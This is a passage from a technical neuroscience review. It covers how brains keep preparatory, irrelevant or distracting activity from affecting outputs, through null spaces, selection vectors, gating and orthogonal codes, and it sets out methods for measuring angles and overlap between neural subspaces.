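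Preparatory activity appears even when a monkey does not have to wait before reaching, which suggests that the orthogonal arrangement does not exist mainly to keep the monkey still. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared reaches made after a go signal, reaches that monkeys started when they chose, and fast, almost automatic reaches. In all three, activity appeared first in the preparatory subspace and then in the movement subspace, though in the fastest reaches the gap was only a few tens of milliseconds. Before self-initiated reaches, preparatory activity grew over time and was strongest just before the arm moved, when a signal holding the movement back should have been fading. The preparatory state for each reach direction was also similar in all three contexts.

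The activity in the preparatory subspace thus seems to set up the movement, and the lack of movement during preparation seems to result from where that activity lies. This weakens the case that the brain separates the two subspaces to prevent premature movement. Separate subspaces might simply suit two computations with different dynamics, with stillness as a side effect.

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reaches a different conclusion, using a model of the circuit between the thalamus and motor cortex. The modellers looked for the best way to bring M1 into the right state before a reach, at first without penalising early movement. The activity ended up in the null space, as they had required, but it strayed slightly into potent dimensions on the way, and the simulated hand drifted. When they added a penalty for early movement, the networks prepared quickly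 within the null space, with the help of continuous feedback. A simpler strategy, a fixed input without feedback, could not keep movement-inducing activity from growing. In this model, at least, staying in the null space throughout preparation takes active control, which appears when early movement is penalised.

### An eye-movement area that does not use the null space

If muscles responded linearly to cortex, the null-space account would be true by definition, because any activity that leaves the muscles silent would lie in the readout's null space. The real alternatives are therefore nonlinear, such as a threshold or a gate. Darlington and Lisberger found evidence for another nonlinear mechanism in the part of the frontal eye fields that controls smooth pursuit, the slow eye movement we use to follow a moving object.

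Neurons in this area begin to fire more while a monkey is looking at a stationary spot that it expects to move. Darlington and Lisberger used 146 neurons from two monkeys to build a linear readout, with one weight per neuron for horizontal eye velocity and another for vertical. They fitted the weights to the start of pursuit in eight directions. On separate trials with other speeds and contrasts, the readout predicted horizontal eye velocity with an r² of 0.85.

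They then applied the readout to the waiting period, as Kaufman and colleagues had done. It predicted that the eyes were moving at about 2.9 degrees per second, on average within two degrees of the target's upcoming direction, although the eyes were still. The angle between the main preparatory dimension and the main pursuit dimension was 65.2 degrees, with a 95 percent interval from 61.4 to 69.2. At that angle, 42 percent of a change along the preparatory dimension also appears along the pursuit dimension. The two dimensions are partly separate, but far from enough to keep preparation out of the movement's readout.

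The angle for the whole population combines two groups of cells whose contributions partly cancel. In the larger group, cells that increased their firing during preparation also tended to do so during pursuit, and the two dimensions were only 26.2 degrees apart. In the smaller group, the relation was reversed and the angle was 151.2 degrees. The overall angle stays below 90 degrees partly because the smaller group also had weaker responses. If the two groups were more evenly balanced, the two dimensions could be orthogonal even though most cells used similar or opposite patterns in both periods.

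Darlington and Lisberger propose that the area's output sets a gain, a number by which the rest of the system multiplies visual motion:

eye velocity = gain × visual motion

While the target is stationary, visual motion is zero, so multiplying it by the gain gives zero, however high the gain. To test this, the experimenters moved the spot at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds while the monkey was waiting. The same brief movement produced a larger eye movement late in the wait than early, matching the growth of preparatory activity. The response was also larger when the monkey expected a fast target, averaging 3.02 degrees per second compared with 2.27 when it expected a slow one. The effect was largest in the expected direction, but it grew during the wait for other directions as well.

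The researchers used these pulses to measure behaviour in separate sessions, so the match between behaviour and neural activity doesn't prove that the neurons set the gain. The design also differed from the reaching experiments. The monkey got no cue on each trial about where the target would go, and learned the direction from blocks of trials in which it never changed. The researchers pooled cells from many sessions and rotated their preferred directions to line them up, but their control analyses, one of them closer to Kaufman and colleagues' method, led to the same conclusion. A still eye or arm therefore doesn't prove that there is a null space. The codes for preparation and movement can overlap considerably without causing movement, provided something downstream blocks the effect of the overlap.

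### From early movement to irrelevant information

Researchers have since looked for these subspaces in other brain regions. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) reports recordings from many regions in mice that licked to report a change in what they saw. In each region, the researchers defined the movement dimensions as those in which activity best matched that of the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and the movement-null dimensions as orthogonal to them. Since the two sets of dimensions are orthogonal by definition, the informative result is how much of the preparatory activity falls in each. In areas that accumulated visual evidence, the evidence and the preparation to lick shared patterns of activity, which differed from the patterns during the lick itself. The separation between planning and acting thus also appears in another species and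 for another movement, and it involves many areas beyond motor cortex.

These findings concern a plan that the brain will soon need but must keep from causing movement too early. The plan only has to stay in the null space for a second or so and then leave it to drive the movement, whereas a distractor should never affect the response. The plan also comes from the monkey's own circuits, after long training on a handful of reaches, while a distractor comes from outside and may be strong or unfamiliar.

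Small leaks also matter more for memory than for movement. Muscles may not respond to a weak input, and a brief one has no lasting effect on a resting arm. A memory circuit like the ring attractor does not correct a push along the ring, so repeated leaks could add up to a memory error even if each were too small to move an arm.

Researchers have also applied the idea to sensory signals. *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control*, a 2025 study of monkeys reaching for moving targets, starts from the hypothesis that when the target's motion does not change the motor output, it affects motor cortex in dimensions orthogonal to the output-potent ones. *Constraints on neural redundancy* gives an example that does not involve withholding a movement. If an animal has to judge a stimulus by its colour and ignore its orientation, activity patterns for the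 same colour and different orientations should all lead to the same readout. Orientation would then occupy the null space of the decision, just as a planned reach occupies the null space of the muscles.

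## Irrelevant evidence in context-dependent decisions

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys, A and F, a patch of moving red and green dots. A symbol at the fixation point indicated whether to judge the dots' main direction or their main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters varied the strength of the two features independently, so the irrelevant feature often favoured the wrong target. Each feature strongly affected the monkeys' choices when it was relevant and only weakly when it was not.

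Much of the research on attention pointed to early selection, or early gating, which weakens the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex, for example in sensory areas. In late selection, the alternative, both features reach the circuit that makes the decision, but the circuit accumulates evidence about only one of them.

### What reached prefrontal cortex

In and around the frontal eye fields, Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which combines several nearby cells. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and later combined them into one population. To find the coding axes, they reduced the data to its 12 largest principal components, fitted axes for choice, motion, colour and context by regression, and then made the four axes perpendicular to one another.

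The published axes are therefore orthogonal by construction, so the regression weights from before the orthogonalisation step are more informative. In monkey A, the four variables had clearly different patterns of weights. In monkey F, the weights for colour and choice were strongly correlated.

While the dots were on, population activity moved gradually along the choice axis towards one of its two ends, as expected if it was accumulating evidence. The dots also pushed it sideways along the motion and colour axes, further when the evidence was stronger, and this push had faded by the time the dots disappeared. Irrelevant evidence pushed it sideways only slightly less than relevant evidence did. Strong irrelevant motion even moved it further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength, yet had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices, while the relevant motion had a large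 effect. The size of the signal in prefrontal cortex therefore can't explain which feature the monkeys used.

The simplest null-space account also fails. It predicts that motion pushes the population along the choice axis when it is relevant and perpendicular to that axis when it is not, so either the motion axis or the choice axis would have to turn when the context changes. Mante and colleagues found that each axis pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts. The motion axis overlapped little with the choice axis in either context, so if the angle alone determined motion's effect, the monkey would always ignore it. These results hold for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A. For colour in monkey F, the researchers could neither accept nor reject early selection.

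### How a perpendicular input can change a memory

To find out how the same input could affect the decision in one context but not in the other, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task. Every unit received noisy motion and colour signals and two inputs that indicated the context. Training required only that a single weighted sum of the units' activity end at +1 or −1, depending on the relevant feature, and did not specify how the network should reach that result.

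When the researchers switched off the sensory inputs, the trained network could rest at any of a series of points that formed a line along the choice axis. This line is called a line attractor, and the position along it stores the evidence so far. The researchers then gave the resting network brief pulses of motion. In both contexts, a pulse first moved the activity along the line by a similar amount. The network's own dynamics then carried the activity further in the same direction in the motion context, but brought it back in the colour context.

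A network with only two dimensions shows how this is possible. Let x₁ hold the memory, and let x₂ be a direction in which activity dies away:

dx₁/dt = 2x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

If x₂ is zero, x₁ keeps its value. Suppose a distractor briefly raises x₂ by 1. This pulse is orthogonal to the memory axis, so it does not immediately change a readout of x₁. But as x₂ decays as e⁻ᵗ, it feeds into x₁, which rises by 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ). By the time the activity settles, the distractor has moved the memory by 2.

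The combination x₁ + 2x₂ predicts this result because it stays constant while the network settles, with the gain in x₁ exactly offsetting the loss in 2x₂. A pulse sets the value of the combination, and x₁ must equal that value once x₂ reaches zero. The weights of the combination, (1, 2), form the selection vector.

The same reasoning works for any line attractor. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, start from the linear approximation near a resting point,

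dr/dt = M·r

where r is the displacement from that point and M a matrix that describes the dynamics. Along the memory axis m nothing changes, so M·m = 0, and activity in all other modes decays. The selection vector s is the corresponding left eigenvector, which satisfies s·M = 0. It follows that

d(s·r)/dt = s·M·r = 0

so s·r stays constant as the network settles. A pulse i sets it to s·i. In the end only a displacement along m remains, and if we scale s so that s·m = 1, its size is s·i. A distractor therefore leaves the memory unchanged in the end if it is orthogonal to s, whatever its angle to m.

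| Dynamics of the memory | Pulse (x₁, x₂) | Angle between pulse and memory axis | Memory change at first | Memory change in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx₁/dt = 2x₂ | (0, 1) | 90° | 0 | 2 |
| dx₁/dt = 2x₂ | (2, −1) | 27° | 2 | 0 |
| dx₁/dt = 2x₂ | (1, 1) | 45° | 1 | 3 |
| dx₁/dt = −x₂ | (1, 1) | 45° | 1 | 0 |

The pulse in the second row has no lasting effect, even though it is only 27 degrees from the memory axis. Predicting its effect from that angle would lead to the opposite error from the first row. The last two rows resemble the trained network. The input and its angle to the memory axis are the same in both, but different recurrent dynamics amplify the input in one context and cancel it in the other.

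The selection vector and the memory axis coincide only if no other direction feeds into the memory. They coincide, for example, in a linear network where any two units are connected equally strongly in both directions. Here, the 2 in the first equation would have to be 0. In other networks, we can't tell from the angle between a distractor and the memory axis whether the distractor will disturb the memory.

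In the trained network of Mante and colleagues, the selection vector lined up with the relevant input and was orthogonal to the irrelevant one. Its direction could change with context because the units are nonlinear. The context input moves the network to a different part of state space, where the linear approximation, and with it M, is different. Orthogonality protects the decision in this network, but it is between the distractor and the dynamics, so a plot of coding axes doesn't show it. The protection also takes time. An irrelevant pulse disturbs the stored evidence until the network has settled, so a choice made before then could still be wrong.

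The network's motion and colour signals lasted as long as the dots did, whereas the signals in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex faded earlier. The selection vector can be calculated exactly in a network, but nobody has measured it in the monkeys.

### Rich and lazy learning

A network can also solve this kind of task by discarding the irrelevant feature, and whether it does so depends on how it learns. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained feedforward networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. The networks saw images of a blurred spot and had to report its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other.

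The outcome depended on the size of the random weights before training. With large initial weights, the hidden layer already mixes the inputs in so many ways that a weighted sum of its units can solve the task. Training then mainly adjusts the output weights and changes the hidden layer little, which is called lazy learning. With very small initial weights, the hidden layer contains little that the output can use, so training has to build a code that suits the task, which is called rich learning.

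Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks coped better with noisy inputs. The rich networks' hidden activity was also simpler. Six principal components captured 95 percent of its variance, compared with nine for the lazy networks. Rich networks maintained their best performance with only three components, while lazy networks needed eight.

In lazy networks, the hidden activity for the different spot positions formed a grid in each context, with horizontal position along one side and vertical position along the other. Rich networks compressed the grid along the irrelevant dimension, leaving a strip that ran along the horizontal direction in one context and along the vertical in the other. Flesch and colleagues call this arrangement orthogonal because the two strips are perpendicular.

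The label can mislead, because the right angle is between the features relevant in each context, and it keeps the two tasks apart. Within a single context, compression is the main protection against the distractor, because it leaves little of the irrelevant feature. The lazy grid is closer to the null-space idea, since it keeps the irrelevant feature at full strength in a perpendicular direction. Both kinds of network solved the task, so good performance alone does not show which arrangement a brain uses.

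The network compresses the irrelevant feature by gating its hidden units. A hidden unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Suppose one context adds 5 to a unit's input, the other subtracts 5, and the stimulus contributes at most 3 in either direction. The unit then responds to the stimulus in the first context and is silent in the second. If the unit receives only the feature that matters in the first context, it no longer transmits that feature in the second. In rich networks, up to about 60 percent of the hidden units responded in only one context. Silencing these units lowered accuracy to around 70 percent, but silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not lower it.

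To look for the same arrangement in people, Flesch and colleagues scanned 31 volunteers as they decided whether to plant pictured trees in one of two gardens. In one garden success depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. The volunteers learned this from feedback, and their accuracy rose from 64 to 88 percent. The researchers measured how much the brain's response patterns differed between each pair of trees and compared these differences with those that several possible arrangements would produce. The compressed, orthogonal arrangement fitted best in dorsolateral prefrontal, posterior parietal and mid-cingulate cortex. Responses in early visual cortex mostly tracked branch density in both gardens.

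People whose brain activity fitted the orthogonal arrangement more closely also applied the two rules more cleanly. The rank correlation was 0.38 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.27 in posterior parietal cortex. A third factor, such as how well each person had learned the task, could have produced both the geometry and the behaviour. The comparison with rich learning is also fairly loose. Flesch and colleagues don't propose that brains begin with small synaptic weights, and they got the same codes from networks with large initial weights by adding a penalty that kept the weights small during training.

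### Disagreement over the same recordings

Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed the prefrontal recordings from the moving-dot task and reached a different conclusion from Mante and colleagues. In monkey A, the compressed, orthogonal arrangement fitted best. In monkey F, a code for motion alone fitted best, according to a correction Flesch and colleagues issued because they had swapped the labels for colour and motion. Timing explains part of the disagreement, since the reanalysis used activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In earlier activity, Flesch and colleagues found something closer to the full grid, with the irrelevant feature still present.

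Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, had already shown that such fading can partly result from the method of analysis. When they allowed each variable in the same recordings to occupy several dimensions, they found that information about both features, relevant or not, lasted for the whole stimulus. It began along one axis and later rotated into others, so it would appear to fade in an analysis that used a single fixed axis. The stimulus values they decoded were slightly closer to zero when the feature was irrelevant, which they interpret as some gating.

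The rotation also makes some later evidence for compression harder to interpret. Flesch and colleagues trained a decoder to read a feature in the context where it was relevant, but the decoder could not reliably read that feature in the other context. The signal might have weakened or moved to directions the decoder did not use.

Aoi and colleagues also found that the neurons' weights for motion and for colour each correlated with their weights for choice, but not with each other. We would expect some correlation with choice even if the inputs don't change with context. In the trained network of Mante and colleagues, the regression axis for a feature matched the true input when the feature was irrelevant, but tilted towards the choice axis when it was relevant, because the accumulated evidence tracks the relevant feature. The estimated angle between a stimulus axis and the choice axis can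 therefore change with context while the actual input stays fixed.

Langdon and Engel (2025) made the most direct challenge to the original conclusion in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. A regression finds directions that correlate with motion or colour, whether or not activity along them affects the choice. Langdon and Engel instead fitted a small circuit of eight interacting nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The circuit has to both reproduce the neural activity and perform the task.

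They first applied the method to artificial recurrent networks that they had trained on the task. In the fitted circuits, the context nodes inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. When they weakened the corresponding pattern of connections in one network, the irrelevant colour began to influence its choices, as expected from the fitted circuit. The same kind of inhibition appeared in all the main groups of solutions among 200 trained networks.

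They also compared two ways of reading motion from a trained network. A decoder trained for maximum accuracy detected a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant, but pushing the activity along the decoder's axis hardly changed the network's choices. Pushing it along the circuit's motion axis did change the choices, and the irrelevant motion signal was weak along that axis. A distractor can therefore be easy to decode from a population and have almost no effect on what the population does.

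Langdon and Engel fitted the circuit to the monkeys' prefrontal activity and found that the irrelevant feature was suppressed in both animals. When they removed the connections between nodes, the fit gave different directions with less suppression, much as in the earlier analyses. The eight-node circuit captured only 11 percent of the total variance in monkey A and 7 percent in monkey F, but the version without connections captured about 1 percent or less.

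Suppression was also weaker when the two features favoured different targets and the monkey chose wrongly. This links suppression to behaviour, but on these trials the irrelevant feature favours the wrong choice, so a choice signal mixed into the motion or colour axis could look like weaker suppression. Langdon and Engel checked that such mixing doesn't account for the suppression itself. Aoi and colleagues could decode the correct context on most error trials as well as on correct ones. This is compatible with weaker suppression on error trials, because the monkey could have known which feature to judge and still failed to suppress the other.

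The inhibition in this circuit is a late form of gating, because the stimulus enters through fixed weights in both contexts and the context nodes then suppress it inside the circuit. Langdon and Engel also found selection vectors in their trained networks and regard them as a local, linear description of the same inhibition. This makes the two accounts more compatible, at least for artificial networks. The circuit model can't show that the suppression happens within the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, because its fixed input weights can't represent a signal that is already weaker on arrival.

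### Telling late selection from early gating

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear dynamical models to the monkey recordings and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. The recurrent dynamics changed with context in one, while the inputs changed only subtly with context in the other. It may therefore be impossible to distinguish between the two in the monkey data with these methods.

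A subtle change in an input can be enough because the input's effect on the choice is s·i, which depends only on the part of the input that lies along the selection vector s. A small change in that part can decide whether a feature affects the choice, while a large change perpendicular to s has no effect. The irrelevant input can be smaller overall than the relevant one and still have the greater effect if it is better aligned with s. Comparing a feature's strength in the two contexts therefore rules out a complete gate, which would let nothing through, but it doesn't rule out selection through the inputs.

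Pagan and colleagues separate three ways in which s·i can differ between contexts, and each has a simple version in the two-dimensional network:

- The input changes along the memory axis, for example from (1, 0) to (0, 0).
- The input changes perpendicular to the memory axis, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and the recurrent dynamics turn this into a difference in the memory.
- The input stays the same but the dynamics change, for example when the 2 in the first equation becomes 0.

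A change along the memory axis affects the memory immediately, while the other two have no effect at first and act gradually as the network settles. Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks with many mixtures of the three and found that all of them produced average trajectories like the monkeys'. Networks trained in the usual way mostly ended up near the third solution, a change in the dynamics. Their resemblance to a brain is therefore weak evidence that the brain also changes its dynamics.

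To measure the timing, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task with sounds. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of short tones, some high and some low, from the left or right. It had to judge either which side had more tones or which pitch was more common. Because the researchers knew exactly when each tone played, they could estimate how the population responded to it. They recorded 3,495 neurons in frontal cortex from seven rats. As in the monkeys, evidence about the irrelevant feature reached frontal cortex, and the choice axes for the two contexts were almost parallel, 1.6 degrees apart on average.

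The rats used different solutions. In some, the effect of a tone on the choice axis differed between contexts almost at once, while in others the difference grew slowly. The same rat could be fast for location and slow for pitch. This variation also predicted behaviour. If the difference takes time to develop, a tone just before the decision should have nearly the same effect whether or not it is relevant, whereas an early tone should count much more when it is relevant. The neural and behavioural measures were related in this way, with a correlation of −0.73 between their slopes, even though the researchers calculated them from different parts of the trial. The theory predicts a negative correlation because one slope runs forward from the tone and the other runs towards the decision.

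An immediate difference suggests that the input has changed, in a sensory area or on the way to frontal cortex, although recurrent dynamics too fast for the recordings to resolve could produce the same difference. A gradual difference is harder to interpret, because it could come from changed dynamics or from a change in the input perpendicular to the choice axis. Pagan and colleagues could not tell these two apart, and say that doing so would require estimating the selection vector in each context.

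Early gating should be detectable in recordings from sensory areas. Mante and colleagues mention unpublished recordings from monkey A's area MT, which processes visual motion, and two other studies with similar tasks. None of them found that firing consistently depended on which feature was relevant. But these findings don't exclude a gate on the pathway between sensory and frontal cortex, and Pagan and colleagues cite several studies on each side of the question. Their own results in rats suggest that the answer may differ between animals, and between features in the same animal.

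## How orthogonality between subspaces is measured

The measured angle between a memory code and a distractor code depends on how the analyst estimates the two codes and how noisy the recordings are. It also depends on how many dimensions the activity occupies, because unrelated codes tend to be closer to orthogonal when there are more dimensions. The methods below compare two codes with each other, whereas the output-null test in motor cortex compared activity with a readout.

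### Estimating the codes

Regression is the most direct way to find the coding axis of a single variable. For their gambling task, Johnston and colleagues fitted each neuron's firing rate with a weight for value, a weight for the side of the screen and a weight for the interaction between the two. Let v be the vector of all neurons' value weights and i the vector of their interaction weights. With left coded as +1 and right as −1, raising an offer from the lowest value to the highest moves the population by v + i on the left and by v − i on the right. These are the two value axes. If v and i are perpendicular and i is half as long as v, the cosine of the angle between the axes is

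(1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6

so they are 53 degrees apart. In this case they would reach 90 degrees only if the interaction were as strong as the effect of value itself.

Bayones and colleagues point out that the weights change over a trial, so the analyst has to choose a moment or period for defining the axis. If a code rotates, the axes for the same two variables can overlap early in the trial and be perpendicular later.

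Analysts often use principal component analysis for a variable that needs several dimensions, such as a remembered location. When applied to the whole recording, it may mostly find changes unrelated to the variable, such as a rise in firing on every trial. One remedy that Bayones and colleagues describe is to average each neuron's activity over the delay for each remembered item, and then find the directions in which these averages differ most. Another is demixed principal component analysis, which splits the activity into parts that depend on time alone, on each task variable and on combinations of the two, and then finds axes within each part.

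A decoder also produces a set of weights, but these describe how to read a variable from the population's activity, not how that activity changes with the variable. In the earlier two-neuron example, where the distractor raised only A, a decoder trained to read the memory on trials with varying distractors will rely on B alone. Its weights are then at 90 degrees to the distractor code, although the memory and distractor codes are only 45 degrees apart.

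### Principal angles

One angle is enough to describe the relation between two lines, but two planes require two angles, called principal angles. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* (2025), which traces the idea to Jordan in 1875, defines these angles one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found in the same way among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

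A single calculation gives all the principal angles between two subspaces. *Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which the columns of U are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of X are the same for the other. The singular values of UᵀX are the cosines of the principal angles.

Suppose a population has four neurons, with the memory code in the plane of neurons A and B and the distractor code in the plane spanned by (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The only overlap is the 0.8 along neuron A, so the singular values are 0.8 and 0, and the principal angles are 37 and 90 degrees.

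Both mathematical papers measure the distance between subspaces by the largest angle, which suits their purpose because two subspaces of equal dimension coincide only if that angle is zero. Orthogonality depends on the smallest angle instead. In the example, the largest angle is 90 degrees even though the distractor leaks into the memory plane along neuron A, and the average of 63 degrees doesn't show how close the closest directions are.

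### How much activity crosses over

Principal angles take no account of how much activity lies in each direction. The alignment index does. To calculate it for memory activity, an analyst measures how much of the variance of that activity falls inside the distractor subspace, and divides it by the most that any subspace with the same number of dimensions could capture:

alignment index = tr(DᵀCD) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ)

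Here C is the covariance matrix of the memory activity, the k columns of D are perpendicular unit vectors that span the distractor subspace, and λ₁ to λₖ are the variances along the first k principal components of the memory activity. The index is 0 if the distractor subspace captures none of the variance in memory activity, and 1 if it captures as much as those k components do.

In the four-neuron example, suppose the memory activity has a variance of 1 along neuron A and 9 along neuron B. The distractor plane captures 0.8² of the variance along A and none along B, so the index is 0.64/10, or about 0.06. Swapping the two variances raises the index to 0.58 but leaves the principal angles unchanged. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* makes the same point with simulated signals from two planes whose principal angles are 30 and 60 degrees.

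In that 2015 paper, a classifier used to identify which plane a noisy signal came from made fewer errors when more of the signal's energy lay along the directions 60 degrees apart.

The index also depends on whether the analyst projects distractor activity onto the memory subspace or memory activity onto the distractor subspace. If most of the variance in distractor activity lies along the fourth neuron, little of that activity enters the memory plane, even when much of the memory activity falls in the distractor plane. The share of distractor activity inside the memory subspace matters more for distraction.

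The index is a share of variance, so it can make a leak look small. For two single axes it equals the square of the cosine, so an index of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees and a leak of 0.2 of the signal's amplitude.

### Cross-decoding

High cross-decoding accuracy can point to either orthogonal codes or a shared code, depending on the test. In *The human posterior parietal cortices orthogonalize the representation of different streams*, a decoder learns to tell two remembered objects apart in one delay condition, such as one without distractors, and is tested in another, such as one with them. According to the paper, orthogonal codes should let the decoder generalise completely. *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* tests whether a decoder trained on a remembered orientation can also read the orientation of the distractor. Here high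 accuracy would mean that the two share a code.

If this decoder generalises completely across distractor conditions, that is evidence that the distractor does not disturb it, which is closer to shielding than to orthogonality. Generalisation would also be complete in an area that doesn't respond to the distractor at all. Accuracy can also stay the same when the codes overlap. Suppose two remembered items put the readout at −5 and +5, with the decision boundary at 0. A distractor that adds 2 moves them to −3 and +7, and the decoder still classifies both correctly if the noise is small. Tang, Herikstad and colleagues give this explanation in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* for finding no drop in decoding between two subspaces that were not orthogonal.

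Poor cross-decoding is just as ambiguous. In higher visual areas, *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation* found no difference between decoding within each kind of orientation and decoding across the two, because the distractor was hard to decode there. Cross-decoding can also fail when the coding axis has not changed. If a distractor adds 10 to the readout in the example above, the two items lie at +5 and +15, on the same side of the boundary, and accuracy falls to chance. Subtracting the average activity in each condition removes this problem.

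The measures can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong:

| Pattern of results | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Small smallest angle, low alignment index | The codes share a direction in which little of the activity varies |
| Low alignment index, cross-decoding between target and distractor above chance | The overlap is small but consistent, and large enough relative to the noise to decode |
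| High alignment index, memory decoding unaffected by the distractor | The decoder uses directions that the distractor doesn't change, or the distractor's push doesn't cross the decision boundary |
| High alignment index, cross-decoding between target and distractor at chance | The codes use the same subspace but arrange the items differently within it |

### Angles expected by chance

Two unrelated codes are often nearly orthogonal. The typical cosine between them, given earlier as 1/√n, shrinks as the number of dimensions n grows. The table gives values for random directions, with angles measured from 0 to 90 degrees, and for random planes whose activity varies equally in all directions.

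| Dimensions available | Average angle between two random directions | Random pairs within 5° of a right angle | Average share of one random plane's variance inside another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57° | 9% | 67% |
| 6 | 69° | 15% | 33% |
| 10 | 75° | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 85° | 61% | 2% |

The correct row is the one for the number of dimensions the activity occupies, which is usually far smaller than the number of neurons. Tang and colleagues recorded 226 neurons, but six dimensions accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance within each of their two subspaces. Random directions in 226 dimensions are about 87 degrees apart on average, so an angle of 75 degrees looks like substantial overlap. If all the activity stayed within six dimensions, 75 degrees would be wider than the average angle between random directions.

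Activity rarely varies equally along the dimensions it occupies. A common measure that accounts for this is the participation ratio, the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. Five dimensions with variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 64/20, or 3.2, so they count as about three equal dimensions. Noise inflates this number because it adds variance in every direction. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) corrects for this with only two repeats of the same stimuli in the same neurons. The method multiplies responses from different repeats, so noise that is independent between them averages out.

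A null distribution built from the data is a better baseline than a formula. The analyst draws many pairs of random subspaces that favour the directions in which the recorded activity varies most, and calculates the alignment index for each pair. The preparation and movement subspaces in motor cortex had a lower index than these random pairs, so they were closer to orthogonal than chance predicts. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, go further and generate artificial data sets that match the real data's covariance across neurons, times and conditions but are otherwise random. If the artificial data produce angles as wide as the real data do, those covariances are enough to explain the angles.

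### Noise pushes angles towards 90 degrees

Errors in the estimated weights of different neurons point in random directions, so they usually make two codes look more orthogonal than they are. If the errors in the two axes are independent, then

measured cosine = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two axes, the correlations we would expect between two independent estimates of the same axis. Take the two value axes with a true cosine of 0.6, or 53 degrees. With a reliability of 0.5 on each side, the measured cosine is 0.3, and the axes appear to be 73 degrees apart. At that reliability, two estimates of the very same axis would be 60 degrees apart.

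The usual remedy is to split the data in half and estimate the reliability directly. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* does this for two observers, dividing the geometric mean of the four correlations between their halves by the geometric mean of the two within-observer correlations. In the example this is 0.3/0.5, which recovers 0.6. That paper splits the neurons because it compares signals that vary from trial to trial. To correct the angle between coding axes, the trials have to be split instead, with the same neurons in both halves. For nearly orthogonal codes, an ordinary average of the four correlations works better than a geometric mean, since some of them will be negative by chance.

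The correction makes a large difference in brain imaging, where reliabilities can be very low. Ritz and Shenhav (2024), in *Orthogonal neural encoding of targets and distractors supports multivariate cognitive control*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood oxygen changes in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They compared the voxel patterns that tracked the strength of a target feature with those that tracked the strength of a distractor. They took the two patterns from different scanner runs so that noise within a run could not create a correlation between them. They also adjusted for noise that neighbouring voxels share.

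Ritz and Shenhav describe the codes as orthogonal in the intraparietal sulcus, where the average correlation was about −0.005, and as aligned in the superior parietal lobule, where it was about −0.016. Both correlations convert directly to angles within a degree of 90. But the reliabilities they report imply that the highest correlation they could have measured was only about 0.07 in the first area and 0.05 in the second. Dividing by these ceilings gives roughly −0.08 and −0.31, or 94 and 108 degrees. An angle of 108 degrees is as far from orthogonal as 72, but the codes point in partly opposite directions. For the intraparietal sulcus, the 95 percent interval runs from about 86 to 103 degrees, not counting the uncertainty in the ceiling.

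A correlation that doesn't differ significantly from zero is weak evidence for orthogonality, because noisy data produce the same result. Ritz and Shenhav therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a zero correlation and a nonzero one. With 29 participants and their standard assumptions, the Bayes factor could favour orthogonality by at most about 5 to 1, which would require an average correlation of exactly zero. The intraparietal sulcus reached about 3 to 1. The maximum also depends on how large a correlation the analyst expects if the codes are not orthogonal. Halving that expected range lowers the maximum to about 3 to 1, and doubling the range raises it to nearly 10 to 1.

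### Right angles that come from the method

Some methods force separately identified subspaces to be orthogonal, just as principal component analysis does with its own axes. The simplest method keeps one subspace fixed and rotates the other until the two are orthogonal. Tang and colleagues object that the result depends on which subspace the analyst fixes, and that the procedure can hide real interference. They instead looked for two sets of activity patterns that reveal as little as possible about each other, as measured by mutual information. This reduced the mutual information from 0.33 to 0.08 bits without forcing the subspaces to be orthogonal.

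Another approach optimises both subspaces together, choosing the perpendicular pair that captures the most variance from the two codes. The angle between the fitted subspaces is then always 90 degrees, so overlap is measured by the cross-projected variance, the share of each code's variance that falls in the subspace fitted to the other. But this method also makes the overlap look smaller. If two coding axes are 60 degrees apart, 25 percent of the variance along one lies along the other. In the best perpendicular pair, each fitted axis is tilted 15 degrees away from its code, and the cross-projected variance is only 7 percent.

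For example, *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction* reports cross-projected variance of 17 to 18 percent in the frontal eye fields during a search task. For two single axes, 17 percent would mean an angle of about 66 degrees. But each subspace in that study had five dimensions, so the overlap could be concentrated in one or two of them.

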